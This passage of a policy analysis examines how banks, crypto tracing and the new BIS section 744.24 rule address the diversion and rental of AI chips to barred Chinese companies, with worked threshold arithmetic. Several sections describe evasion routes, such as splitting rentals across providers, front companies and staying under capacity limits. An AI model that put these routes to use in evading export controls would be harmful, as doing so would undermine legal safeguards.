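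It is less clear that any one bank saw both. Maruccia reports that some of the sellers were paid by wires that originated in China. If those wires went directly to the sellers, Janford's bank had no record of them. A seller's bank would have seen an electronics distributor receiving money from abroad. It would have noticed the mismatch only if it had known the order was in Janford's name.

In its announcement, the Justice Department credits Homeland Security Investigations, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service and BIS with the investigation, and does not mention a bank or a suspicious activity report. A bank may still have alerted investigators, because such reports are confidential and prosecutors would not normally cite one. The case therefore shows what banks could have noticed, but is not evidence that they missed it.

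Bank records did help prosecutors build the case. Ho faces nine counts of money laundering and Raymond seven, in addition to the conspiracy counts. Under American law, sending money into the country to promote certain crimes is money laundering even if the money was clean, so a wire that pays for smuggled chips can itself be a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years per count, the same as for an export violation.

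A bank can't rely on the country a payment comes from to find such customers. The Justice Department traced more than $50 million of Hao Global's incoming wires to China, but Earthmade's $176 million came from companies in Malaysia, as the Los Angeles Times reports. A filter for large transfers from China would have flagged Hao Global but missed Earthmade.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when what it tests for is rare. Suppose a bank handles a million business payments, of which 100 pay for diverted chips. Its software flags 90% of the diversions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. These numbers are invented, and real software would probably do worse.

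| | Diversions | Honest payments |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |

The bank gets 10,089 alerts, and 90 of them are right:

90 ÷ 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

About one in 112 of these alerts (0.9%) is for an actual diversion. If the software caught all 100 smugglers, that share would rise only to just under 1%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest payments, the bank would get about 1,090 alerts, and 8% of them would be correct.

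Reviewing 112 alerts to find one diversion can be worthwhile when a single diversion can be worth millions of dollars. If each alert took half an hour, two or three analysts could review all 10,089 in a year. But the bank's own records don't show what the customer bought, so half an hour with them often won't be enough to tell whether an alert is a real diversion. The analyst then has to ask the customer, and a smuggler who already has fake contracts can send one to the bank. Thousands of honest customers also have to explain themselves, and some may move to a bank that asks fewer questions.

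The bank also pays for this work and gains little from it. It can reduce its risk by reporting anything doubtful, which leaves FinCEN and investigators to sort out the false alarms. New rules may discourage this. In April and July 2026, FinCEN and the banking regulators proposed that banks concentrate on high-risk customers and that supervisors pursue "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated ones, according to Morrison Foerster. Fewer routine reports would leave more time for serious cases, but a bank that overlooked a single case like Janford would have little to fear from its supervisor.

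### Combining payments with customs and license records

Export declarations, license applications and the monthly reports that BIS now receives contain much of the information that banks lack, such as what the goods are, who the consignee is and who the end user is. Matching these records with payments could show that a payer is not the consignee, or that a company that buys servers for its own use in Texas later appears as the exporter of "adapters" to Canada.

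Suppose, in the invented example, that the government's records make it possible to pick out the 5,000 payments in the million that are for accelerators, and that these include all 100 diversions. The same software would then flag 90 diversions and only 49 honest payments, so about two in three alerts would be right. But if half of the smugglers declared their chips as something else, their payments would not be among the 5,000. The software would then catch only 45 diversions, even though about half of its alerts would still be right.

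Investigators would need to look for missing records as well as contradictory ones. A company would be worth visiting if it has paid a chip distributor millions of dollars but has no export declarations, no data center and no other visible use for the chips. American records also end at the first foreign port. A later shipment from Malaysia to China would appear in Malaysian customs data, if anywhere, and a payment in yuan between two Asian banks need not go through a bank in New York.

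No US agency has a complete record of payments to check. FinCEN receives the reports that banks file but does not hold a record of every wire transfer, so in practice a bank has to become suspicious first. After the bank files a report, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may give it further information that establishes the bank's knowledge of a violation. BIS then expects the bank to stop financing the customer's illegal exports and, if necessary, close the account.

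A smaller and easier change would be to let banks confirm the parties, goods and quantity on an export license directly with BIS. BIS does not currently confirm licenses to third parties, so a bank that wants to know whether a customer has a license must ask the customer for a copy. If the customer provides the application number, the bank can look up the status of the application in a BIS online system. Direct confirmation would make a forged copy much less useful and would require no new database.

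### The end of ownership reporting

The Corporate Transparency Act was meant to give FinCEN a register of the people who own American companies. Investigators could have used it to look up the owner of a shell company, and banks could have compared it with what the customer told them. FinCEN suspended the reporting requirement for American companies in March 2025. On 11 August 2026, it announced a final rule, effective three days later, that permanently exempts them. According to Morrison Foerster, only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they have to name only owners who are not US persons.

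Morrison Foerster describes the rule as part of a wider effort by regulators to reduce burdens and focus on higher risks. A register of all small companies has its own base-rate problem, since most of them are honest and millions of owners must file so that investigators can look up a few.

But the exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. A buyer in Shenzhen who registers a Hong Kong company to do business in Florida may have to report owning it. If the same buyer forms a new company in Delaware, neither the buyer nor the company has to report anything. Anyone trying to hide their ownership will choose Delaware, so the reporting duty falls mainly on foreign owners who aren't hiding.

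The register might not have exposed Janford, since an investigator who wasn't already looking for Ho and Li would not have recognized their names. It would have been more useful against a buyer who splits one large order among several companies, because a search for the owner's name could have revealed the other companies. Banks must still ask their customers who owns them, but each bank sees only its own customers' answers, and a buyer with five companies can use a different bank for each.

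## How traceable are bank, crypto and anonymous payments?

Every bank that handles a transfer receives the names of those involved, so a buyer with something to hide might prefer to pay another way. The table compares six kinds of payment, and its last column gives a rough estimate of how much a buyer can spend in one purchase without unusual difficulty.

| Payment | Who can see it | Names | How long the record lasts | Freezing or reversal | Practical size |
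|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | The banks that handle it | Payer and payee | At least five years in the US | Banks can freeze the money but rarely get it back once spent | No real limit |
| Card | Card issuer, card network, merchant and its bank | Cardholder | Usually several years | Cardholder can dispute a charge for months | Thousands of dollars |
| Company-issued stablecoin | Anyone | None on the ledger | Permanently | Issuer can freeze it | Many millions |
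| Bitcoin-type coin | Anyone | None on the ledger | Permanently | Nobody can reverse it, but an exchange can freeze coins it holds | Many millions |
| Privacy coin | Payer and payee | None on the ledger | Permanently, but outsiders can't read it | Same as Bitcoin | A few million |
| Cash or prepaid voucher | The people present, or the voucher's issuer | Often none | Cash leaves no record, vouchers leave the issuer's | Police can seize cash, an issuer can cancel a voucher | Thousands of dollars |

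### Names in private records

The records of the payment for the 125 servers are split between three countries. American investigators can get the New York records themselves, but they usually have to ask the local authorities for help with the accounts in Kuala Lumpur and Taipei, which can take months.

Card payments are easier to reverse. A cardholder can dispute a charge months later, and the merchant often bears the loss, so a cloud provider that accepts cards has a financial reason to check for stolen ones. The card issuer normally knows who the cardholder is, but that doesn't identify a thief using the card number, and some prepaid cards are issued without verifying the holder's name.

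Cash leaves no record unless someone makes one. American businesses must report the payer's name when they receive more than $10,000 in cash. BIS has long advised exporters to be suspicious of a customer who offers cash for an expensive item that buyers would normally finance.

### Following coins on a public ledger

Bitcoin's blockchain is a public list of every transfer, showing the amount, the time, and the sending and receiving addresses. An address is a string of characters, and a user can create as many as they like, so investigators have to work out which addresses belong to the same user and then who that user is.

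Investigators start by grouping addresses whose coins are spent in the same transaction. Suppose a buyer holds 2, 3 and 5 bitcoins at three addresses and pays a seller 9. The buyer's wallet software combines all three amounts in one transaction and signs for each address with a separate secret key. One person probably holds all three keys, so investigators put the addresses in one group. If a later transaction combines coins from one of these addresses and a fourth address, they add the fourth to the group.

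Investigators can also keep following a payer's money by identifying the change from a payment. In an example from *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019), a user with 1 bitcoin pays someone 0.25. The wallet has to spend the whole coin, so it sends the remaining 0.75 to a new address that also belongs to the payer. But the ledger doesn't mark which amount is the change, and an investigator who guesses wrong will follow someone else's money.

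Grouping addresses doesn't reveal who owns them. To identify the addresses of an exchange, a company that trades crypto for ordinary money, investigators can make a small deposit there and note the address it gives them. Every address in the same group then probably belongs to that exchange. *BlockSci* (2017), which describes a free analysis program, explains that this labelling requires dealing with service providers and can't be automated on a large scale. Companies such as Chainalysis and Elliptic specialise in it and sell the results to exchanges and police.

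Most blockchain trails become useful when they reach an exchange, which usually has the customer's identity documents and bank details. In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), for instance, agents used an outside service to find the group of addresses that belonged to an illegal website. They then subpoenaed the exchange Coinbase for information on customers who had paid those addresses, and searched the house of one of them. A federal appeals court held that he had no constitutional right to privacy in the blockchain data or Coinbase's records, so the agents had not needed a warrant for them.

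A bank may delete its records after five years, but a blockchain ledger is permanent, so investigators who identify an address ten years after a payment can still see everything it sent and received.

### How often is the grouping right?

To measure the accuracy of a grouping method, researchers need a set of addresses whose real owners they know. A software flaw provided one in 2015. Instead of downloading the whole ledger, some Bitcoin wallets request the transactions that concern them from other computers, and the flaw exposed which addresses these requests covered. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) reports that a researcher, Nick, obtained 37,585 users' wallets this way and tested several methods on them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) reports that shared spending identified more than 69% of the addresses.

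The method therefore missed up to 31% of the addresses, and an investigator relying on it would underestimate what a typical user owned. This test is the best direct evidence here, but all the wallets had the same flaw. Most of their owners were also probably not trying to hide, and a careful smuggler would be harder to trace.

Wrongly grouping addresses is more dangerous than missing some, because it can lead investigators to an innocent person. When several users agree to combine their payments in one transaction, the shared-spending method treats them as one owner. It also merges all the other addresses it had already assigned to each of them, so a single error can join thousands of unrelated addresses. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* warns that wrong groupings can cause false convictions.

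There is less evidence on the other methods. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* cites a machine-learning method that grouped addresses with 77% accuracy, but that figure counts missed links and false links together. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) reports that researchers lacked reliable data on change addresses and often published new methods without measuring their accuracy. The commercial programs that police use combine several methods with private information, so a test of one method doesn't give a program's error rate.

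Small errors also add up over a long trail. If each link is right 90% of the time, an invented figure, and the errors are independent, a trail of three links is right

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

of the time. That is good enough to decide whose exchange records to request, but too low to convict anyone without further evidence.

American courts have nevertheless allowed juries to hear such evidence. In *United States v. Sterlingov*, prosecutors used Chainalysis software to link a defendant to Bitcoin Fog, a service that hid where coins came from. The defence objected that nobody had established the software's error rate. Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence in February 2024 because he found the method reliable enough for a jury to consider, which is a lower standard than measured accuracy. The jury convicted Sterlingov the following month. Prosecutors in a chip case would be safer using the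 ledger to find bank, shipping and email records, and building the case on those.

### Privacy coins and mixing

Monero, the best-known privacy coin, also has a public ledger, but it hides the facts that tracing depends on. The payer's software creates a new address for every payment, which only the payee can recognise. It encrypts the amount in a way that still lets other computers confirm that nobody has created money from nothing. It also lists the coin being spent among decoys, other people's coins taken from the ledger.

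Under rules that Monero adopted in 2022, each spent coin appears with 15 decoys, so an outsider sees 16 candidates. Each of those came from a transaction with 16 candidates of its own. After three steps back there are up to

16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096

possible paths. Investigators can rule some of them out. Early versions chose decoys badly, and researchers could often identify the real coin by elimination. Investigators can also look for an amount that leaves one exchange and reappears at another soon afterwards. But there is nothing like the shared-spending method to give them a reliable starting point.

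Mixing services offer some of this privacy to Bitcoin users by pooling many customers' coins and paying each customer back in different ones. The customer has to trust the service, which may keep records or steal the money. Police can also seize its computers.

American policy has recently become less strict here. On 5 October 2026, FinCEN (2026) withdrew two proposals as part of the Trump administration's "deregulatory agenda". The first concerned self-hosted wallets, where users hold their own keys instead of leaving them with a company. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules*, banks and crypto firms would have had to keep records of payments over $3,000 to or from such wallets, and report those over $10,000. They would also have had to collect information about people who weren't their customers.

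The second proposal would have required them to report international transactions that involved mixing. Critics objected that its definition of mixing covered ordinary precautions, such as using an address only once. When the Treasury withdrew the proposal, it acknowledged that criminals still use mixing to obstruct investigations and said it could act again if necessary, as the Voice of America journalist 조 reports in *미 재무부 “북한 불법 금융활동 대응 조치 주저않을 것…감시 지속*. Crypto firms that transmit money must still register, keep records and report suspicious activity.

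### Stablecoins and the power to freeze

A dollar stablecoin suits a large purchase better than Bitcoin because its price barely moves between the order and the payment. Anyone can trace stablecoin payments on a public ledger, often more easily than Bitcoin payments, since stablecoin users tend to keep the same address and their payments don't produce change (leftover funds returned to the payer). The issuer can usually freeze tokens by adding the address that holds them to a list of blocked addresses in the program that records who owns the tokens. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, regularly blocks addresses at the request of police.

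The issuer can freeze tokens only if someone identifies the right address while the tokens are still there. If a seller exchanges them for bank money within an hour, the issuer has nothing left to freeze.

In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 turns much of this practice into law. It covers tokens meant for payments that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of money. Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) reports that issuing them without federal or state authorization becomes unlawful on 18 January 2027. Exchanges and similar firms have until July 2028 to stop dealing in non-compliant tokens, although some restrictions on foreign ones begin in January 2027.

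The stablecoin rules that matter most for tracing are not yet final. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a banking regulator, completed its rule on 21 October 2026 but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule (National Law Review, *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule, Establishing a Federal Framework for Payment*). FinCEN and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury's sanctions office, had proposed that rule in April. It would treat stablecoin issuers as a new class of financial institution and penalise them for a weak sanctions program, according to Business Law Today's *From Money Transmitters to PPSIs* (2026). Issuers would also need the technical ability to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions (Greenberg Traurig, *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*). By 19 November, the Treasury had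 sent its anti-money-laundering rule to the White House for final approval (Keely 2026, *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK*).

Issuers would still know few of the people who use their tokens. A June proposal would limit their identity checks to direct customers, because regulators considered it unfeasible to check everyone who holds a token (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*). If a direct customer sells tokens to a trader who passes them to a chip smuggler, the issuer sees the trader's and smuggler's addresses but not their names. In August, the Treasury proposed extending liability under the act to exchanges, which know more of these users. But according to Sanneh, this raises new compliance questions about tokens issued abroad (2026, *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*).

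An issuer's power to freeze tokens also suits sanctions better than export controls. A company on the Entity List can still own money, so an issuer has no general duty to freeze its tokens. To freeze them, the issuer would need a court order or some other legal ground, such as evidence that the tokens are payment for an illegal export.

### The Travel Rule

The names behind a crypto payment can also be shared outside the ledger. The Travel Rule requires a financial firm to pass on the names of the payer and payee when it sends $3,000 or more to another financial firm. FinCEN applies this rule to crypto exchanges as well as banks. If a customer of one exchange sends $5,000 in bitcoin to a customer of another, the ledger shows two addresses, and the exchanges send each other the names separately. A transfer between two self-hosted wallets involves no financial firm, so nobody has to send the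 names.

Other countries have stricter thresholds. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, lets countries set a threshold of up to $1,000 or €1,000. The European Union's rule has covered crypto transfers of any size between service providers since the end of 2024.

FATF revised its standard on payment transparency, Recommendation 16, in June 2025. When individuals send each other cross-border payments above a threshold amount, the payments should carry the payer's name, address and date of birth in a standard form. The revision also clarifies which firm in a payment chain is responsible for the information, and requires checks that can reveal a mismatch between the payee's name and account. Card purchases of goods and services remain largely exempt. Countries have until the end of 2030 to apply the changes.

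This will help banks more against fraud than against chip diversion. Payments carry the account holder's name, so if a shell company pays for the servers, the bank sees the shell company's correct name but not the name of the company in Shenzhen that gave it the money.

In 2020, FinCEN and the US Federal Reserve proposed lowering the threshold for keeping records of cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. FinCEN wanted to make the same change to its Travel Rule threshold, and the agencies considered stating explicitly that the rules cover crypto. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that they withdrew these plans in November 2026. They had received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters feared that the change would burden small institutions and push people who send money home towards less supervised services.

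The existing Travel Rule stays in force at $3,000, although The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026) wrongly describes the agencies as rescinding it. Friling Law's *Weekly Regulatory Update* (2026) points out that withdrawing a proposal doesn't repeal firms' existing duties. The agencies said they withdrew the proposal because years had passed and crypto markets and the law had changed, so they may propose something similar later.

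The choice between a $250 and a $3,000 threshold is irrelevant to the $30 million server order but matters more for rentals. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, a foreign tenant who rents one H100 around the clock owes $250 after about four days and $3,000 after about 46. Weekly payments of $460 would have exceeded the proposed $250 threshold but fall below the current $3,000 one. The lower threshold would have given investigators records of many such payments, along with records of far more people sending money to relatives. Inflation also gives some support to commenters who wanted a higher threshold, because it has cut the real value of the $3,000 limit by more than half since 1995, when the limit was set.

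### Can anonymous money defeat controls on compute?

A buyer who can pay anonymously can evade customer and payment checks much more easily on a small purchase than on a large one, because large sums are hard to convert and large orders are hard to deliver.

One limit on anonymous payments is that privacy coins are not very liquid, so large trades can move their price a lot. In April 2025, someone converted about $330 million in apparently stolen bitcoin into Monero, according to the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT, and Monero's price rose by around half within a day. That sum would buy roughly 10,000 H100s. A thief can accept a bad exchange rate on stolen money, but a company paying for servers this way would lose a large part of its budget. Dollar stablecoins don't have this problem, since more than $200 billion worth is in circulation, but their issuers can freeze them.

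The buyer or seller also has to convert the crypto at some point, because server makers pay their staff, suppliers and taxes from bank accounts. A seller who received $30 million in Monero would have to sell it through an exchange that handles privacy coins, and then explain to a bank where the money came from. Fewer exchanges now handle these coins. Binance, the largest, dropped Monero in 2024, and European Union law will bar crypto firms from offering accounts for privacy coins from July 2027. Governments can also act against individual exchanges. According to Friling Law, in November 2026 FinCEN prohibited US financial institutions from processing transfers involving the exchange MEXC, to which it attributed at least $16 billion in illicit transactions.

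Conversion points slow down a state with skilled hackers and plenty of time, but they do not stop it from moving large sums. North Korean hackers stole about $1.4 billion in crypto from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 69% was still traceable, 4% was frozen and 28% had "gone dark". The untraceable part was worth nearly $400 million.

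Spending the money on chips is a separate problem. A large server maker normally expects a bank transfer from a company it has checked, and an offer of $30 million in crypto would be a warning sign. The buyer also needs a delivery address for the 125 servers, which weigh around 16 tonnes in total, at about 130 kilograms for each eight-chip H100 server. The lorries, customs declaration and electricity bill would be visible whatever the payment method.

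None of this applies to a tenant, who receives only a login. The last column below is an estimate that takes these limits together.

| Compute | Cost | Could the buyer stay anonymous? |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, rented for 30 days | About $2,000 | Yes, if the provider asks only for payment |
| Eight H100s, rented for 30 days | $15,800 | Yes, but with fewer providers to choose from |
| One server of eight H100s, bought | $200,000–320,000 | Possibly, from a small reseller |
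| 1,000 H100s, bought | $25–40 million | Very unlikely without a front company |
| 10,000 H100s, bought | $250–400 million | Almost certainly not |

The claim therefore holds for a fraudster who needs a few chips for a month, but not for a company that wants to train a large model. For purchases between these sizes, a front company is usually more useful than anonymous money, because the seller and the bank will accept its name.

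The known chip cases fit this pattern. No public case of AI chip diversion documents that a buyer paid for the chips in crypto. Prosecutors describe wire transfers to Hao Global and Janford Realtor, and money sent from Malaysian shipping companies to Earthmade. This evidence is limited, because diversions paid for in crypto might never have come to light without bank records to help investigators find and prove them. But a barred company also has good reasons to prefer a bank, because China has banned crypto trading since 2021, and a wire to a foreign front company is cheap and looks normal.

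Crypto could be more useful to a barred company earlier in the chain, when it pays its intermediary. In June 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Iurii Gugnin, the founder of a crypto payment company called Evita, with evading sanctions and export controls. He allegedly moved about $530 million, most of it received as Tether's stablecoin, into the American financial system for foreign customers, and helped Russian customers obtain controlled American technology. A supplier paid this way receives an ordinary bank transfer with no sign that the money began as crypto, so refusing to accept crypto offers no protection. The supplier's bank sees only the payment company. The payment company's own bank has the best chance of discovering the real customer, if it asks whose money it is moving and compares the answer with the invoices.

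## Must a cloud provider know who is renting its chips?

American law does not require a cloud provider to identify everyone who rents an accelerator. But since 19 November 2026, a data center outside the United States has had to know whether it is renting large amounts of computing power to barred companies. If it can't or won't tell its chip supplier, the supplier may have to stop selling to it.

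### Why barred companies could rent

BIS took the view in January 2009 that the EAR did not cover renting out computing capacity, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned similarly about software. An American company could let foreigners use a program on its server as long as they could not download it or receive a license key.

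These opinions became much more important in October 2022, when BIS began restricting advanced AI chips. Chinese companies could now rent chips abroad that they could not buy, and data centers in neighbouring countries grew to meet the demand. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to a lawyers' commentary in the National Law Review (2026). Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China, but companies had less reason to risk smuggling when they could apparently rent the chips lawfully.

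The US government first tried to identify cloud customers because of hackers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department, in Executive Order 13984, to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment and internet addresses, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking, so in practice it would have had to ask everyone.

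The proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, a duty that came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in force. The Commerce Department has apparently never finalised the rule.

According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, in May 2025 BIS told chip suppliers to treat it as a red flag if a cloud provider would use the chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS said it was concerned that such models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Chinese companies could therefore still rent chips to train commercial models, such as a shopping assistant.

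The Remote Access Security Act could have settled the matter by letting BIS control the remote use of an item as well as its shipment. The House passed the bill by a wide margin in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale. Congress is due to adjourn before Christmas (Holland & Knight, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next*, 2026), and a bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when the next Congress begins in January. BIS had supported the bill but went ahead without it in November.

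### How section 744.24 works

The November rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. Exporters need a license to send accelerators, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center that they know provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to barred companies. BIS calculates that computing power by adding up the TPP of the chips those companies can use. It reviews applications case by case and allows no license exceptions.

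The 1,000 H100s in the Malaysian order have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. The data center would stay below the threshold if a Shenzhen company rented 700 of them, but would exceed it if the company rented 800.

BIS also counts access through "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a tenant's computing across several buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Two sites that a cloud company runs as one pool of capacity would qualify even if they were in different countries.

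The control continues after delivery. Suppose the Malaysian data center has only local tenants when the servers arrive, then rents 800 chips to the Shenzhen company a year later. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a license even though the chips haven't moved. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing them. Anyone who ships such chips without a license must also tell the recipient about the restriction and keep a record of doing so, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

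A barred company can't avoid the rule just by putting another company's name on the rental contract. BIS also counts computing power that a data center provides to a permitted customer if that customer trains or helps train AI models for a barred company, or provides models to one. The last condition is so broad that it seems to cover a Singaporean developer that trains its own model on 800 rented H100s and then sells a Chinese retailer access to it, even though the retailer never chose what the chips computed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centers to need new contract terms, because existing ones may not entitle them to ask about their customers' customers.

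### When a data center will not answer

The exporter needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, so it might prefer not to ask about it. But if the data center does not supply adequate records of its customer checks, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the concern before going ahead.

The National Law Review commentary calls this due diligence "two layers deep" because a server maker must examine its customer's customers. The data center has a strong reason to cooperate because it will need more chips. But the server maker sees only the records the data center provides, and a complete set of false ones could satisfy it. BIS could address this by requiring an independent audit of a sample of tenants, much as it requires a laboratory to test a sample of the H200s bound for China.

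Lenders are affected too. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists companies that finance foreign data centers among those whose customer relationships may change. For example, a bank might lend $30 million against servers and expected rent, then learn that the main tenant needs a license. If BIS refuses one, the borrower could lose most of its income.

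### Recommendation systems and the February deadline

BIS exempts computing power that barred companies use only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. A Chinese shopping app can therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to choose which products to show each customer. Whoever relies on the exemption must give BIS the company's name, the total TPP and a description of the checks performed.

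The same chips can train a language model, so the exemption depends on what the tenant runs from day to day. It also excludes any system that generates text, images, software or other content, or that includes a model that does. This may rule out many newer recommendation systems, because developers increasingly build them with language models. The provider would have to understand its tenant's software well enough to tell whether the exemption applies, but many providers promise not to look at it.

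Data centers that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to barred companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by that date is not enough. BIS did not define "significant volume", although WilmerHale thinks it probably meant the 12 million threshold. An operator that applies in December cannot control how quickly BIS decides, and may have to prepare to remove its largest tenant while it waits.

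Section 744.24 doesn't cover data centers in the United States because chips installed there have not left the country, according to the National Law Review commentary. The 2024 proposal would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, wherever the servers were. Without it, a barred company that rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia can attract less scrutiny under these rules than one that rents them in Johor. American providers still have to obey sanctions law and may not knowingly support weapons programs, but these duties don't require a general check on customers.

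### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

Dividing the threshold by the TPP of an H100 gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

With the more exact TPP of 15,832, a data center exceeds the threshold at 758 H100s, which require 95 eight-chip servers. The National Law Review commentary makes the same calculation for newer hardware.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units that exceed the threshold |
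|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

BIS's earlier limits were looser. In May 2025, it directed exporters' attention to data centers of more than 10 megawatts, while 95 H100 servers draw only about 1 megawatt before cooling. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders let a single buyer acquire, without a license, 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. That limit covered a year's purchases, while the new one covers capacity available to tenants.

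The new threshold also takes no account of time. A company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds it, while one that rents 750 for three years does not. The second company gets far more computing done. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. On 757 H100s, the same number of chip-hours would take

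2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,680 hours

or about five months. A barred company could therefore train a model that was close to the state of the art at the end of 2024 without its provider needing a license under section 744.24. The leading developers of 2026 use far more computing power, and at this scale a barred company would need years to match one of their training runs.

### Dividing the demand

The threshold applies to each data center or group of linked data centers. A company that rents 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers has 7,500, which cost about $14.8 million a month at October's price. Each rental stays below 12 million TPP, and the providers may not know about one another.

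The company would get less from these chips than from 7,500 in one building. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which takes a fast network. But some methods require less communication. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains separately for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used a similar method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s across three continents. That was a small demonstration, and a larger model would put more strain on the connections. Serving a finished model to users is much easier to divide, because each request can go to a different data center.

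It is unclear whether ten providers become "linked" when a customer uses their chips together in one training run. BIS includes digital connections, but it seems to have meant the operators' networks. The EAR also forbid transactions intended to evade a license requirement, so splitting a contract for that purpose could be a violation in itself. The violation could go unnoticed, however, because no agency receives a list of every provider's tenants.

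The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says BIS did not make clear whether an operator must add up the chips rented by separate barred customers. If three Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same data center, a cautious operator will count 900 and apply for a license, while another may count each company's 300 separately and conclude that it doesn't need one.

In BIS's view, the headquarters test also covers a barred company that uses more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS mentioned no minimum data center size, so the test closes part of the gap. In a data center with 1,000 H100s, a single tenant crosses that threshold at 501 chips. A single tenant reaches 12 million TPP first only in data centers with more than about 1,500 H100s. To stay below both limits, a barred company therefore has to use no more than half of the computing power in each data center, which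 rules out small providers that would depend on it.

### Did the 2023 rule already cover rentals?

BIS says the more-than-half test has applied since 2023, because the headquarters test covers chips shipped "for" a barred company. The National Law Review commentary ridicules this as a retroactive prohibition. Critics can also draw several arguments from BIS's own conduct.

When BIS published the test in October 2023, it asked for comments on how to address cloud computing services, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). BIS would have had less reason to ask if it believed the test already restricted the largest rentals. In May 2025, it called training AI models for Chinese companies a red flag for weapons and military uses, but did not mention that selling the chips might already require a license. When BIS confirmed the headquarters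 test in May 2026, it said the guidance did not require bona fide data center operators to stop using or servicing their chips, according to Crowell & Moring.

BIS can answer that the 2009 opinion was about the cloud provider, who exports nothing by renting out a machine, while the 2023 test is about the exporter who ships the machine. If a server maker delivers 1,000 chips to a building that a data center company put up for one tenant from Shenzhen, it makes sense to say that the chips are "for" that tenant. On this view, the EAR applied to the sale of the chips even though it never applied to the rental.

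That is a reasonable reading of "for" when a tenant takes the whole building, but the word doesn't imply a 50% limit. An exporter in 2024 could hardly have guessed that it needed a license for a tenant with 51% of the capacity but not for one with 49%. This matters in court because the Supreme Court held in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own regulation if the reading would unfairly surprise the people it binds. BIS would have a much better case against a seller who knew that a barred company had ordered the whole data center.

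BIS advises suppliers to report themselves. Doing so would usually reduce a supplier's penalty, but the supplier would be admitting to a violation that a court might not recognise.

### Did Congress give BIS this power?

Section 744.24 may exceed BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act, which lets it control exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to be expanding that authority by regulating remote access services that companies outside the United States provide to each other. Critics can also argue that the Remote Access Security Act would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. That is weak evidence at best, because agencies sometimes support a bill only to remove doubt about their authority.

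BIS has a strong legal basis for regulating shipments of new chips, because these are ordinary exports and BIS has long restricted exports according to their end use. It also has a fair argument for regulating a data center that starts renting chips to a barred customer after delivery, because the EAR have long defined a transfer within a country to include a change in end use.
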